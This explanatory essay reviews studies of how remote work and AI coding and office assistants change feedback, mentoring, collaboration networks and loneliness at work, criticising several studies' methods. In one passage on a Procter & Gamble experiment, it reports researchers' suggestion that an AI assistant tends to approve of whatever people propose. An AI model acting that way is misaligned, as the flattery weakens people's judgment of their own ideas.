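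Most of the gap in feedback between one-building and split teams disappeared after the offices closed. While the offices were open, engineers on one-building teams received 23.9% more comments on each change than engineers on split teams. After the closure, they received 7.1% more. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore 16.8%, or 18.3% (about one and a half comments per change) after adjusting for lasting differences between individual engineers. Comments from people outside the team showed no such fall, so it is unlikely that one-building teams had simply been doing work that needed more comments before the pandemic.

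Engineers at home could have written just as many comments, since the system was online, but sitting together seems to have made people readier to ask for them. While the offices were open, engineers on one-building teams asked 48% more follow-up questions than those on split teams, and these exchanges accounted for about half of the extra feedback. To assess the comments' quality, the researchers had outside engineers rate a sample of 5,377 and trained an algorithm to predict ratings for the rest. Comments classed as helpful, well explained or likely to change the code fell by more than comments in general.

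Working in separate buildings a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback between teammates as much as working several states apart. Teams held short daily meetings, and everyone usually joined by video if one member couldn't attend in person. One distant colleague could therefore weaken ties between people who still sat together. Pairs in the same building exchanged 14.5% less feedback when a teammate worked in the other building.

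When the offices closed, engineers on one-building teams lost more comments per code change than similar engineers on split teams, and beginners lost the most. The table shows the differences.

| Group | Extra comments lost per change |
|---|---|
| All engineers | 1.5 |
| Engineers newer to the company | 2.0 |
| Younger engineers | 2.5 |
| Women | 3.7 |
| Men | 1.0 |

When women no longer worked near their teammates, about 15% fewer people commented on each of their code changes, while the number hardly fell for men. Emanuel and colleagues infer that women were more reluctant to ask for feedback from a distance. The sales agents in Sandvik and colleagues' experiment had similarly held back.

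Giving this help took senior engineers' time. Before the closure, senior engineers on one-building teams wrote 0.76 fewer changes a month for the company's main program than those on split teams, a large difference given that a typical engineer wrote about two. The gap disappeared once everyone was at home. One senior engineer called the findings "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and worried that it was because she was mentoring less.

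The comments also seem to have had a lasting effect. Engineers who had sat with their teammates before the pandemic wrote better code when everyone was working from home and receiving similar amounts of feedback. They were about 3 percentage points less likely to make a change that the company had to reverse at once. This suggests that the reviewers had taught them as well as catching their mistakes. The evidence here is weaker than for the comments, because the researchers had no data on code quality from before the offices closed and could not rule out that these engineers had always been better.

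When the company required three days a week in the office, engineers whose teammates were in the same city again wrote better code than engineers on scattered teams, and the benefit was larger for newer and younger engineers. Experienced engineers on same-city teams again wrote less code.

The company also tended to hire older engineers while its offices were closed. Fewer than a third of new engineers were under 29, compared with more than half before and after. It may have preferred engineers already trained elsewhere. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that remote work could explain 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, though they advise caution about the figure. A shortage of junior jobs in those years is therefore not, on its own, good evidence of an effect of AI.

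### Free access to a coding assistant

Engineers at the retailer asked less because they were further apart. An AI assistant could have the same effect on people at neighbouring desks, by answering a question before they put it to each other. GitHub Copilot, which became generally available in June 2022, suggests the next lines of code as a programmer types. (Microsoft's office assistant, also called Copilot, is a separate product, which researchers have studied through email and meeting records.)

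*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of generative AI on open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Programmers keep much of this software on the website GitHub, where each project has its own repository. GitHub ranked repositories by a secret formula and gave maintainers of those that ranked high enough free access to Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Other maintainers could pay $10 a month after a free trial.

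Hoffmann and colleagues compared maintainers within 100 ranks of the cut-off on either side, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should closely resemble each other, since nobody outside GitHub knew the ranking formula. Two of the five researchers worked for GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, which sell Copilot.

During the first year, coding's share of eligible maintainers' recorded activity rose by 5.4 percentage points from a baseline of 43.4%. The share for project management, which includes assigning problems to people and reviewing code, fell by 10 points from 40.2%. These are shares of recorded actions, so they don't show how people divided their time. Eligible maintainers requested fewer reviews and reviewed less of other people's code. They also made more "pushes", which add code directly, and slightly fewer "pull requests", which ask someone else to accept it.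 The changes were larger among people who had joined GitHub more recently.

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that developers with Copilot were less likely to seek help from other people. That is plausible, but they could not observe it directly, because GitHub doesn't record when someone decides not to ask a question.

### Seventeen fewer collaborators

In the study, eligible maintainers had 17 fewer collaborators, against a baseline of 22, a fall of 79.3% based on unrounded figures. Hoffmann and colleagues repeat this result in their April 2025 revision.

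The collaborator count is a running average of the distinct people a maintainer interacts with in public repositories, and it tends to be higher for those who work on large projects. A maintainer who moves from a project with 25 other contributors to one with three can lose 22 collaborators on this measure, even if she only ever exchanged advice with two people and still does. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the fall in the count as a move from larger projects to smaller ones.

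Eastwood reports in *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time* that developers using Copilot reduced their collaboration with peers by nearly 80%. But Hoffmann and colleagues compared maintainers who were eligible for free access with those who were not, and most in both groups never used Copilot. About 10% of maintainers just outside the eligibility cut-off used it at some point in the year, and eligibility raised this by only 6.14 percentage points, to about 16%.

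The fall of 17 is thus an intention-to-treat effect. If eligibility mattered only because it led more people to use Copilot, dividing the fall by the increase in use gives the effect on each added user:

17 ÷ 0.0614 ≈ 277

Each added user would have lost about 277 collaborators, but the average maintainer had only 22. For this to be true, the 61 added users among 1,000 maintainers would have had to start with about 17,000 of the group's 22,000 collaborators, more than three-quarters of the total.

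The calculation is inexact because free access may also have led people who would have paid for Copilot to use it more, and the records miss people whose employers paid. But eligibility would have had to raise use by about 77 percentage points for the loss per added user to be no larger than the average maintainer's 22 collaborators. Adjusting for maintainers' experience and standing reduces the estimated loss of collaborators from 17 to about 15, which still implies 239 lost per added user.

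The fall in project management fails the same test even more clearly. If every added user had gone from doing only project management to doing none, the average share would have fallen by 6.14 points, but Hoffmann and colleagues report a fall of 10. The most likely explanation is that maintainers on the two sides of the cut-off differed in some way unrelated to Copilot.

Another estimate in the 2024 version supports this. It uses difference-in-differences to compare maintainers' work in the year before and the year after Copilot's general release. Coding rises by only 0.4 points and project management falls by 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by the same increase in use gives a fall of about 18 points per added user, which is large but possible. The study is modest evidence that Copilot moved people from managing projects to writing code. It is poor evidence of how many collaborators they lost, because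 Hoffmann and colleagues give no such estimate for collaborators.

The count of collaborators also covers only public projects. Some 45% of Copilot use occurred in weeks when the maintainer did nothing in a public repository and was working on private projects, perhaps with colleagues at a company. Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, warns in LaMontagne's *Beyond Productivity* that working more independently could limit opportunities for mentoring. The risk is real, but a count of collaborators can't measure it, because one of them may be a mentor and the other 21 near-strangers.

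### Questions that now go to Claude

Interviews can show more directly whom people ask for help. Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI model Claude and the programming tool Claude Code, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed the first 53 people who responded. Their answers were not anonymous, so staff may have been reluctant to criticise their employer's product. Those with strong opinions may also have been keener to take part. Participants were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which are now several generations old.

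Many employees had begun taking their questions to Claude first. One asked far more questions than before and sent 80–90% of them to Claude. Colleagues may not get many fewer questions, though. For example, someone who used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks 50, with 85% going to Claude, still asks colleagues seven or eight. Another employee depended on the team 80% less but described the remaining 20% as crucial.

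About half said that collaboration in their team had not changed. Among the rest, some were glad not to take up a colleague's time. One still wanted help from colleagues and disliked it when they answered a question with "have you asked Claude?"

A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but thought that they were getting better answers and learning faster. The engineer may be right about the learning, since call centre agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues who had used an AI assistant still worked faster when it failed. But the engineer was judging the juniors' learning while having less contact with them than before. Experiments on learning to code with AI test the claim more directly.

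### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic's staff also worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. The company calls this the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires coding skills that people may lose by relying on Claude too much.

One employee explained that an engineer who tracks down a hard fault alone reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but learns how the system works by doing so. Claude can often go straight to the fault, which saves time but removes that learning. The engineer may not notice the loss until Claude makes a mistake that only someone who knew the rest of the system would spot.

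A security engineer described Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest. Recognising the danger took experience. Another senior engineer mostly used Claude when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned to judge by programming without AI. Someone starting out now would need to work deliberately to develop the same judgment.

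Some people at Anthropic disagreed, saying they were learning faster because they could test more ideas. Others compared Claude to earlier programming languages, which took over low-level work such as managing memory. Most engineers lost a deep understanding of memory as a result, but software development carried on. The comparison is only partly fair, because the software that translates a programming language follows fixed rules, so engineers rarely have to check its output line by line. More than half of Anthropic's staff said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to Claude, and they need to be able to judge the rest for as long as they have to check it.

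Some engineers occasionally solved a problem without Claude to keep in practice, which is sensible for people who already have the skill. Beginners can practise alone too, but without a reviewer they may not find out what they got wrong.

### Loneliness and pair programming

Fiona Fung, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code team, said its members worked so much with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, that the job had begun to feel lonely (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*).

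The company responded with hackathons, where staff build something together in a short time, and with pair programming lunches, where employees showed each other how they used Claude Code. In pair programming, two people work on the same code, so each can see what the other does and ask why. Fung thought the hackathons and lunches were both successful and said she learned something whenever she watched a colleague work.

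There is good reason to expect some benefit from Anthropic's lunches. Programmers in Murphy-Hill and Murphy's study learned by watching colleagues, and sales agents in Sandvik and colleagues' experiment gained from arranged meetings. Anthropic has published no comparable test of its lunches.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Rogelberg that pair programming used to mean working through a hard problem together, and now increasingly means seeing how a colleague uses the AI tools. This knowledge is useful, and the pairing may well relieve loneliness, but a beginner who learns how a senior engineer instructs an agent has not necessarily learned how that engineer recognises bad code. The pair could cover both by also reviewing the agent's output together, with the senior engineer explaining what looks wrong, although this would again take up the senior engineer's time.

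### More code to review

Coding tools can increase the amount of reviewing as well as code. When Anthropic adopted Claude Code across its engineering organisation, accepted changes per engineer per day rose by 67%. If every change needs two reviewers, as at the retailer, an engineer who makes three changes a week needs six reviews from colleagues and has to give about six in return. At five changes a week, the number rises to ten. Reviewers then have to work faster, write less code themselves or leave some of the checking to software.

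A reviewer who is short of time may approve or reject a change without explaining why. The engineer who submitted the change may also learn less from the comments the reviewer does make. Engineers who wrote a faulty line themselves can work out what they had misunderstood, but those who got it from an agent can pass the comment on to the agent.

Research on the first version of Copilot suggests that the extra work can fall on experienced people. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites Song and colleagues (2023), who found that open-source projects received 5.9% more code contributions after adopting Copilot but spent 8% more time on coordination. A project may therefore need more coordination even if some of its maintainers do less. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) attributes the drop in productivity to a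 heavier maintenance burden and technical debt (shortcuts in code that make later changes harder). Its researchers could not see who used Copilot, so they studied contributors to Microsoft's own projects, who were more likely to have access during the trial release.

Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that the coding agent Claude Code took without human input roughly doubled on average, from about 10 to 21. People intervened about four times per session, down from six. One Anthropic engineer estimated that at least 70% of the job had become reviewing and revising code instead of writing it.

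Rogelberg reports that in April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one type of error, work that Anthropic said would have taken a person four years. If someone spent ten minutes reviewing each fix, the reviews would take about 133 hours, most of a working month. Ten minutes might be plenty for a simple repair but far too little for one that affected other parts of the system.

One employee told Anthropic that on days when everything broke, they did not understand why and realised they had "no idea what I've been up to". When people wrote the code themselves, a review meant that at least two people had thought about each change. If an agent writes a change and its user approves it after a quick look, perhaps nobody understands it well enough to explain it to a colleague.

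## Office assistants: what records of workplace contact show

Office software logs meetings, calls and emails, so researchers can check whether office workers have less contact with each other once they have an AI assistant. Two field experiments measured this contact. One found an increase and the other found no clear change, although people in surveys often say they turn to colleagues less.

### Centrality and clustering

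Network researchers treat people as points and the ties between them as lines. Ana, Ben and Carla, from the earlier example of strong ties, all work with one another. Two other colleagues, Dev and Ewa, work only with each other.

In its simplest form, Ana's centrality is the share of the other four people that she has ties to. She has ties to two of them, so her centrality is 0.5. Her clustering is the share of pairs among her contacts that have a tie. Her contacts form only one pair, Ben and Carla, who work together, so her clustering is 1.

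If Ana starts working with Dev, her centrality rises to 0.75. Her contacts now form three pairs (Ben and Carla, Ben and Dev, Carla and Dev), and only the first pair has a tie, so her clustering falls to a third. Her tie to Dev is a bridge in Granovetter's sense, because it is the only path between the two groups.

Ana's clustering would also have fallen, from 1 to 0, if she had never met Dev but Ben and Carla had stopped working together. A fall in clustering can therefore mean either that someone gained a tie or that two of their colleagues lost the tie between them.

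In a network of who asks whom for knowledge, the direction of the questions also matters. Ana could be central because many people ask her questions or because she asks many people questions, but she would be a likely teacher only in the first case.

### Less email but no fewer meetings

Microsoft 365 Copilot adds an AI assistant to the programs people use for email, meetings and documents. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, tested it in a randomised trial at 66 firms. Each firm chose which employees would take part and gave Copilot to a random selection of them, starting between September 2023 and April 2024. The researchers used Microsoft's usage records to track the workers for up to 24 weeks.

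The researchers estimated the effect of being offered the assistant (the intention-to-treat effect), then adjusted for how much the offer had raised use to estimate the effect on users, as in the calculation for the GitHub study. The results differ between versions of the paper.

| Version | Workers | Weekly email hours saved per worker offered Copilot | Hours saved per user | Share of those offered Copilot who count as users |
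|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6,000 | 1.4 | 3 | About 47% (implied) |
| Second | 7,137 | 1.3 | 3.6 | About 36% (implied) |
| Latest | 7,137 | 1.4 | About 2 | 80% |

The saving per user differs between versions mainly because they define users differently. The second version counted only people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks, while the latest counts the 80% who used it at all and looks at the second half of the trial. The effect of being offered Copilot hardly changed. The latest version puts it at a cut of about 12%, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*.

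Workers offered Copilot spent less time on email but replied to about as many conversations. In the second version, which gives the most detail, workers had been answering about 13.6 email conversations a week, and the offer of Copilot changed this by less than a tenth of a conversation. They opened about seven fewer emails a week, out of 158, perhaps because they read Copilot's summaries instead. The researchers measured email time from the messages people opened, so they may have missed some time spent reading summaries.

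Meeting time did not change detectably. Workers had been spending 5.2 hours a week in scheduled meetings on Microsoft Teams, and those offered Copilot spent about five minutes more. Allowing for chance, the true change could be anywhere from almost nothing to a rise of about ten minutes. For regular users, it could be anywhere from two minutes less to 24 minutes more. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large fall in scheduled meetings, but it does not rule out a modest rise.

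Dillon and colleagues think workers mostly changed what they could change alone. A worker can handle email differently without consulting anyone, but shortening a weekly meeting requires everyone who attends to agree. Documents with several editors are a partial exception. They took 12 days on average, and regular Copilot users finished the ones they led about three days sooner, possibly because Copilot helped them keep up with other people's edits.

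Few of the workers' close colleagues also had Copilot. The researchers scored each pair of workers on their shared meetings, calls, emails, chats and documents. A pair with average contact on all five scored 5, and those scoring above 8 counted as close colleagues. The average worker had seven close colleagues. For half of the workers, no more than 11.9% of these colleagues had Copilot, or fewer than one in seven.

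Among the other half, the average share was 37%, and the effects were not significantly different. But even these workers typically had only two close colleagues with Copilot, so the trial can't show what happens when a whole team gets it. Its main outcomes also measured hours, messages and meetings, not whom workers were in contact with. If a worker had replaced an hour-long meeting with a beginner by one with a manager, her recorded meeting time would have been the same.

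### More contact, but less of it for a beginner

Counting the colleagues a worker meets would not show whether beginners get less help, because people can meet more colleagues and still spend most of their time with a familiar few. Suppose Ana has worked with Ben for years and Carla is a recent recruit. After Ana gets an AI assistant, she starts meeting Dev too, but spends more of her time with Ben and less with Carla. Ana now meets more colleagues, but Carla may get less help from her.

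| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with Ben | 3 | 6 |
| Hours with Carla | 2 | 1 |
| Hours with Dev | 0 | 1 |
| Total hours | 5 | 8 |
| Colleagues reached | 2 | 3 |
| Ben's share of the hours | 60% | 75% |
| Ana's clustering | 1 | 0.33 |

In an invented example, Ana spends more time with colleagues and sees more of them, but spends half as much time with Carla as before. A rise in Ana's total contact could equally have left her time with Carla unchanged. But newcomers have no long-standing ties, so if the extra contact goes mostly to such ties, they stand to gain the least. To understand how skill is passed on, it would be more useful to know how many hours beginners spend with experienced colleagues than how many hours everyone spends together.

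Clustering can fall because people are busier. *Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* (2026) notes that as physicists publish more, they gain collaborators and their clustering tends to fall, so it adjusts both measures for the number of publications. An office worker who takes on more projects probably meets more people who don't know each other, with or without an assistant. So a fall in clustering after people get an assistant wouldn't necessarily mean that their teams were breaking up.

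### An assistant with company knowledge

An assistant that draws on a company's own information could also affect ties by helping people answer their colleagues' questions. Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues tested one with 316 employees of a European technology services firm (*GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, 2026). Some employees used the assistant for three months while the others worked as usual. Those with the assistant became significantly more central than the others in both the network of who worked with whom and that of who shared knowledge with whom.

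The effect depended on the job. Specialists, who provided technical support, gained more centrality in the knowledge network than generalists, who worked in sales. The sales staff gained most in productivity, which the researchers measured by the number of projects they carried out. Colleagues thus seem to have sought out the specialists more, even though an assistant with company knowledge might have replaced them as a source.

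A simpler explanation for part of this is that salespeople are handling more projects. If a salesperson asks technical support four questions per project and goes from five projects to six, the specialists get 24 questions instead of 20, even though the salesperson relies on them no more for any one project.

The researchers have posted two abstracts that describe the random assignment differently. In the revised one, the firm randomly assigned members of 42 teams, while in the other, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, it randomly assigned whole teams. Both designs are reasonable, but they have different weaknesses.

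If the firm assigned the assistant to whole teams, the comparison is between about 21 teams and another 21, assuming an even split, and a few unusual teams could affect the result. If it assigned the assistant to individuals, people with and without it worked side by side, and colleagues may have moved their questions from one group to the other. Suppose two specialists each get five questions a week. One receives the assistant and starts giving better answers, so three of the other's questions move to her. She now gets eight questions and he gets two, a gap of six, although the team still asks ten in total.

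The title of the revised version refers to density, the share of possible pairs of people who have a tie. The five people in Ana's group make ten possible pairs. They started with four ties, a density of 0.4, and Ana's tie to Dev raised it to 0.5. Density would not rise if people moved questions from one specialist to another but kept at least one contact with each. To show that an assistant adds contact across a firm, researchers therefore need to count all the ties as well as compare people with and without the assistant.

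### Why an assistant might add contact

One possible reason, included in the revised abstract by Büchsenschuss and colleagues, is that the assistant saves time and people spend some of it with coworkers. Dillon and colleagues' trial gives this idea little support, because workers spent over an hour less on email each week but not detectably longer in meetings. They also gained about 1.4 hours of what the researchers call concentration time, but this is any stretch of at least half an hour in the working day without email, so it could include a long chat with the person at the next desk.

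Workers may also keep the time they save for themselves. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found almost no correlation between the time workers saved with AI and changes in their output, because they took most of that time as leisure during working hours. Some of that leisure may be spent talking with colleagues, which can lead to advice about work. But the finding weakens the assumption that workers use the time they save on email to collaborate.

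Another reason is that people want someone to check what the assistant produces. Software engineers with coding tools already produce more changes for their colleagues to review. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) finds that people who use AI for a task intend to ask colleagues for less help, but it also reports a possible exception. When the task was proofreading, people felt more connected to colleagues when the assistant had access to company knowledge than when it was a general one. The researchers suggest that people may have valued a colleague who could judge whether the assistant had applied that knowledge properly.

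Having a colleague check their work can help a beginner learn, if the colleague explains what is wrong. Checking can also be a burden. A manager who spends an hour correcting a report that its author barely read has more contact with the author, but neither may gain much from it.

An assistant can also help people find the right person to ask. If it answers a question from an old project file and names the engineer who wrote it, a salesperson who had never heard of her can ring her. This would create the kind of tie between groups that raises centrality and lowers clustering. It also lets people look for help beyond the next desk, whereas Sandvik and colleagues observed that most sales agents who needed help turned to whoever sat beside them.

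Büchsenschuss and colleagues offer two related explanations for the rise in contact among people with the assistant. The first, which appears in both versions of the abstract, is that the assistant may make a specialist a more useful source, because she can combine her expertise with company information that she would otherwise have to look up. The second is that the assistant acts as a translator and makes collaboration easier. The revised abstract reports the same main results but replaces this second explanation with the idea that the assistant saves time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that contact rose than of why it did.

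How long the extra contact is likely to last depends on the reason for it. If people meet mainly to check the assistant's output, they may stop as the output becomes more reliable or as they become less careful. If a question leads to an introduction to a knowledgeable colleague, the two could stay in contact after it is answered.

### What the logs leave out

Dillon and colleagues could not see the content of messages or meetings, so a half-hour call in which a senior analyst explains why a forecast is wrong looks the same in their data as one in which she dictates the corrections. The difference matters a great deal for a beginner, who might be able to spot the next bad forecast only after hearing the explanation.

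The measure of meetings also left out spontaneous calls and could not include in-person conversations, which are often how people ask quick questions. If an assistant replaced a dozen short questions across a desk and added one scheduled meeting, the log would show only the meeting.

Meeting records can also make a network look more closely connected than it is. If researchers count a tie between every two people who attend the same meeting, a meeting of four people adds up to six ties and a meeting of ten adds up to 45, even if many of them never speak to each other. Dillon and colleagues saw a small rise in large meetings at the start of their trial and thought Copilot training sessions were the likely cause.

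Transcripts can fill some of these gaps. *Collaboration Signatures* (2026) uses transcripts, collected with employees' consent, of 45,426 online meetings held over five months at a large multinational technology company. It traces which meetings continued earlier ones and how agenda items split and merged between them. Such data could show whether a senior colleague returned to a beginner's problem week after week, which is better evidence of mentoring than a count of shared meetings. But people who know they are being recorded may be slower to admit that they don't understand something, as call-centre agents have reason to be.

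Trust is harder still to read from a log, so researchers usually have to ask people about it. Two people may exchange many emails because they work well together, or because they distrust each other and want a written record. Vorvoreanu, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *New employee Copilot usage*, used surveys, interviews and diaries to study 125 interns at Microsoft. More frequent users of Copilot felt better socialised at work. The assistant may have helped them settle in, but interns who were already comfortable there may also have been readier to try the company's own product.

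A planned field experiment would measure help-seeking more directly. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, registered by researchers at Georgetown and Oxford, is scheduled to run from July 2026 to February 2027. It will compare people working alone and in teams, with and without AI, and record how often they consult teammates and supervisors and at what point in their work. The timing is useful because a count alone would not distinguish a beginner who asks a supervisor how to approach a problem from one who asks for approval of a finished AI draft, and the first has more chance of learning how the supervisor thinks.

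## Asking AI in place of a colleague

Office logs record contact between people, so they don't include questions that workers ask only an AI assistant. To study those questions, researchers have given people tasks with and without a human partner, or asked them where they go for help.

### A partner or an assistant

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with a human partner at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees each spent a day online developing a proposal for their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair made up of one research specialist and one person from the commercial side. About half of the individuals and half of the pairs got an AI assistant built on GPT-4, a model far weaker than current ones. Expert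 judges scored the proposals without knowing who had written them or how.

| Compared with one person without AI | Proposals | Quality | Positive feelings | Negative feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 115 | +0.24 | +0.27 | No clear change |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores varied among people working alone without AI. If those scores followed a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 would put a typical proposal ahead of about 64% of that group's proposals.

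One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI scored higher than pairs without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that 60% of what AI added for people working alone came from replacing a partner. They get this figure by treating the smaller gain among pairs as help that any worker would need, so the estimate is at least as uncertain as that gain.

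AI also supplied some of the knowledge a colleague would have brought. Research specialists working alone without AI leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards marketing ones, but the two groups' ideas were about equally technical when they used AI.

Staff who seldom developed new products gained 0.32 from working alone with AI. Pairs without AI gained about the same when at least one member did such work regularly. Two inexperienced people without AI did little better than one, though this estimate is imprecise. For a day, AI therefore helped inexperienced staff about as much as an experienced partner would have. Nobody measured their work without AI afterwards, as researchers did for the call-centre agents during outages, so it is unclear how much they learned.

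People working alone with AI matched the pairs' output for one day, but that comparison doesn't measure what two people might build over years. The 241 pairs were mostly strangers from different departments. A chemist who has spent a day with a marketer may ring her six months later to ask whether customers would accept a thicker lotion, while a chemist working alone with AI might write an equally good proposal but would not have met her. The researchers compared the proposals and did not track which pairs stayed in touch. Sandvik and colleagues did follow their sales agents over time and found a lasting gain.

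The participants had also been at the company for more than ten years on average, so they had more experience than a recruit would for judging the assistant's suggestions. Much of that experience must have come from working with other people.

Even these experienced staff seem to have judged their ideas less well with AI. Everyone wrote down five ideas and chose one to develop, so a random pick would find the best idea 20% of the time. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs who used AI. The ideas were better on average with AI, so the chosen ones were still better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that an assistant tends to approve of what people propose, while a human partner is more likely to object. People may also find it harder to judge ideas they didn't fully think up themselves. The difference is modest, but judgment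 is the skill people need most when they check AI's work.

The results on feelings need some caution. Participants rated their enthusiasm, energy and excitement, and their anxiety, frustration and distress, before and after the task. They had signed up partly to learn about AI, so some of the excitement may have come from getting to try it. The ratings also didn't cover trust, and a person can enjoy a task without coming to trust anyone. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute involved in the research, and one of the researchers had earlier been a paid consultant to the company, although the researchers say they kept full independence.

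### Whether people would still ask

Workers might still want a colleague's opinion on a task after an AI assistant has helped with it. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow and colleagues asked 248 American office workers to imagine preparing part of a presentation due that day. Each worker read ten short scenarios and said how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback in each. For nearly all the workers, two of the ten scenarios did not involve AI. The study collected 2,444 judgements on a scale from 1 to 5.

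Scores for intended help-seeking were 0.24 points lower when the imagined worker had used AI, equivalent to about one person in four moving down a whole point. The scores stayed above the midpoint for every kind of task, so people still expected to want some help.

| Task | Fall in intended help-seeking with AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming new products | 0.41 | Yes |
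| Improving a draft | 0.26 | Yes |
| Seeking reassurance about one's view of a past project | 0.17 | No |
| Searching for competitors' products | 0.12 | No |

The last two results are weak evidence that AI doesn't affect those requests. The fall for reassurance was statistically significant before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but not after. Search had the lowest scores overall, and some participants said that a colleague would add little to a factual search or that they didn't want to bother anyone with one.

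It made no clear difference whether the imagined worker had used AI for support or let it do the whole task. But help-seeking was 0.31 points higher when the worker had used the assistant in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see the conversation, than when they had used it privately. The AI scenarios were split evenly between shared and private use, so private use must have lowered help-seeking by about 0.39 points and shared use by about 0.09.

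Participants gave sensible reasons for this. In a shared workspace they could ask for help "without me having to explain it from scratch", and colleagues could see that they had already tried, which would make asking less embarrassing. But the colleague might have to read a long exchange with a chatbot to find out what the question is.

Chow and colleagues recruited only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it. Sceptics might be less willing to ask AI instead of a colleague. Participants also reported only what they would do, and it is easier to say you would consult a colleague than to interrupt one on the day of a deadline. Every participant judged a scenario without AI first, and scores fell slightly as they went on, but this would account for only about 0.02 of the 0.24 difference.

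The imagined colleagues were peers with similar experience, so the study concerns mutual help more than mentoring. In the scenarios with AI, junior staff scored half a point lower than managers, and the researchers describe non-managers' relationships with colleagues as more vulnerable. But this comparison leaves out the scenarios without AI, and junior staff may have been less inclined to ask for help anyway. It also includes only 21 managers.

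### What workers say they already do

Surveys ask about real habits. In October 2026 Harvard Business Review published one by BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. They surveyed just over 1,000 full-time desk workers in the United States. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) reports these answers:

- 83% said AI took the place of a teammate when they needed quick information.
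- 37% said it took the place of a routine conversation or check-in.
- 20% said they habitually went to AI instead of their colleagues.
- 49% said teammates came to them less often because those teammates went to AI first.

Convenience is probably a large part of why workers ask AI instead of a colleague. In a 2025 Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers that SmarterArticles also cites, the most common reason for choosing AI over a colleague, given by 42%, was that it is available at any hour. Feeling less indebted may be another reason. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* cites Zhai and Qu, who found that people who got help from AI felt less indebted than those who got it from a colleague, and went on to ask AI for more help.

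Some people who used to answer colleagues' questions miss being asked. A manager at a building materials company told the researcher Zach Mercurio, "No one really asks me anything anymore," and wondered what purpose he served. He may also lose chances to learn from the people who ask, as Sue learned from Jared.

The survey also linked asking AI to weaker teams. Werdmuller (2026), in *AI can weaken relationships between people*, reports that trust and coordination were at least 20% lower and attributes this to turning to AI. He quotes a more cautious passage from the original article, in which they only "seemed to erode". This kind of survey compares workers who often turn to AI with those who seldom do. Workers may trust their colleagues less because they stopped talking to them, or they may have turned to AI because their colleagues were already unhelpful.

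BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* uses an earlier survey to estimate what employers lose to "workslop", its term for AI output that looks finished but isn't. At $186 a month for each of the 40% of workers who had received any, it puts the cost at about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. BetterUp has a commercial reason to stress the problem, because figures like these help to sell coaching. The workers' answers may still be accurate, but it would be useful to have the same questions asked by someone with nothing to sell.

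### Loneliness

Research linked AI at work to loneliness before most office chatbots existed. *No Person Is an Island* (Tang and colleagues, Journal of Applied Psychology, 2023) found that people who often worked with AI were lonelier, slept worse and drank more alcohol, according to the summary in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*. They also felt a greater need for company and helped their colleagues more, so loneliness might lead to more contact at work, at least for a time.

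Yu and colleagues (2026) surveyed service employees in China and found that those who worked more with AI asked for less help, apparently because they felt they already had what they needed. Someone who gives more help and asks for less could have as many conversations as before but would learn less from them.

A newer survey deals with loneliness directly but can't confirm what Tang and colleagues found. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI is my best friend in my work'* describes the survey, in which Constance Noonan Hadley and Sarah Wright questioned 1,545 American knowledge workers who regularly used AI. Of these, 74% used it for some kind of personal or social support, 52% felt moderately or highly lonely at work, and only 12% said AI had made them less lonely. This is fair evidence that AI is a poor cure for loneliness, but it doesn't show whether AI causes loneliness, because the survey had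 no comparison group of people who didn't use AI.

Workers can also feel more distant from each other and still like their work more. ITWeb reports on a survey of more than 30,000 people in the United States by ADP, which sells personnel software. The survey linked AI to feeling detached from others in the office, but also to greater engagement and motivation. The staff at Procter & Gamble might have enjoyed their day with the assistant even if they would not have wanted to work that way for a year. An employer that measured only engagement could miss the detachment.

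### Why surveys and logs disagree

Many workers say they now ask AI some of the questions they used to ask colleagues. Yet at the European technology services firm, people with an AI assistant gained contacts, and in the trial of Microsoft's Copilot, people using the tool spent no less time in meetings. These findings could all be true if AI replaces short questions while joint work continues or grows.

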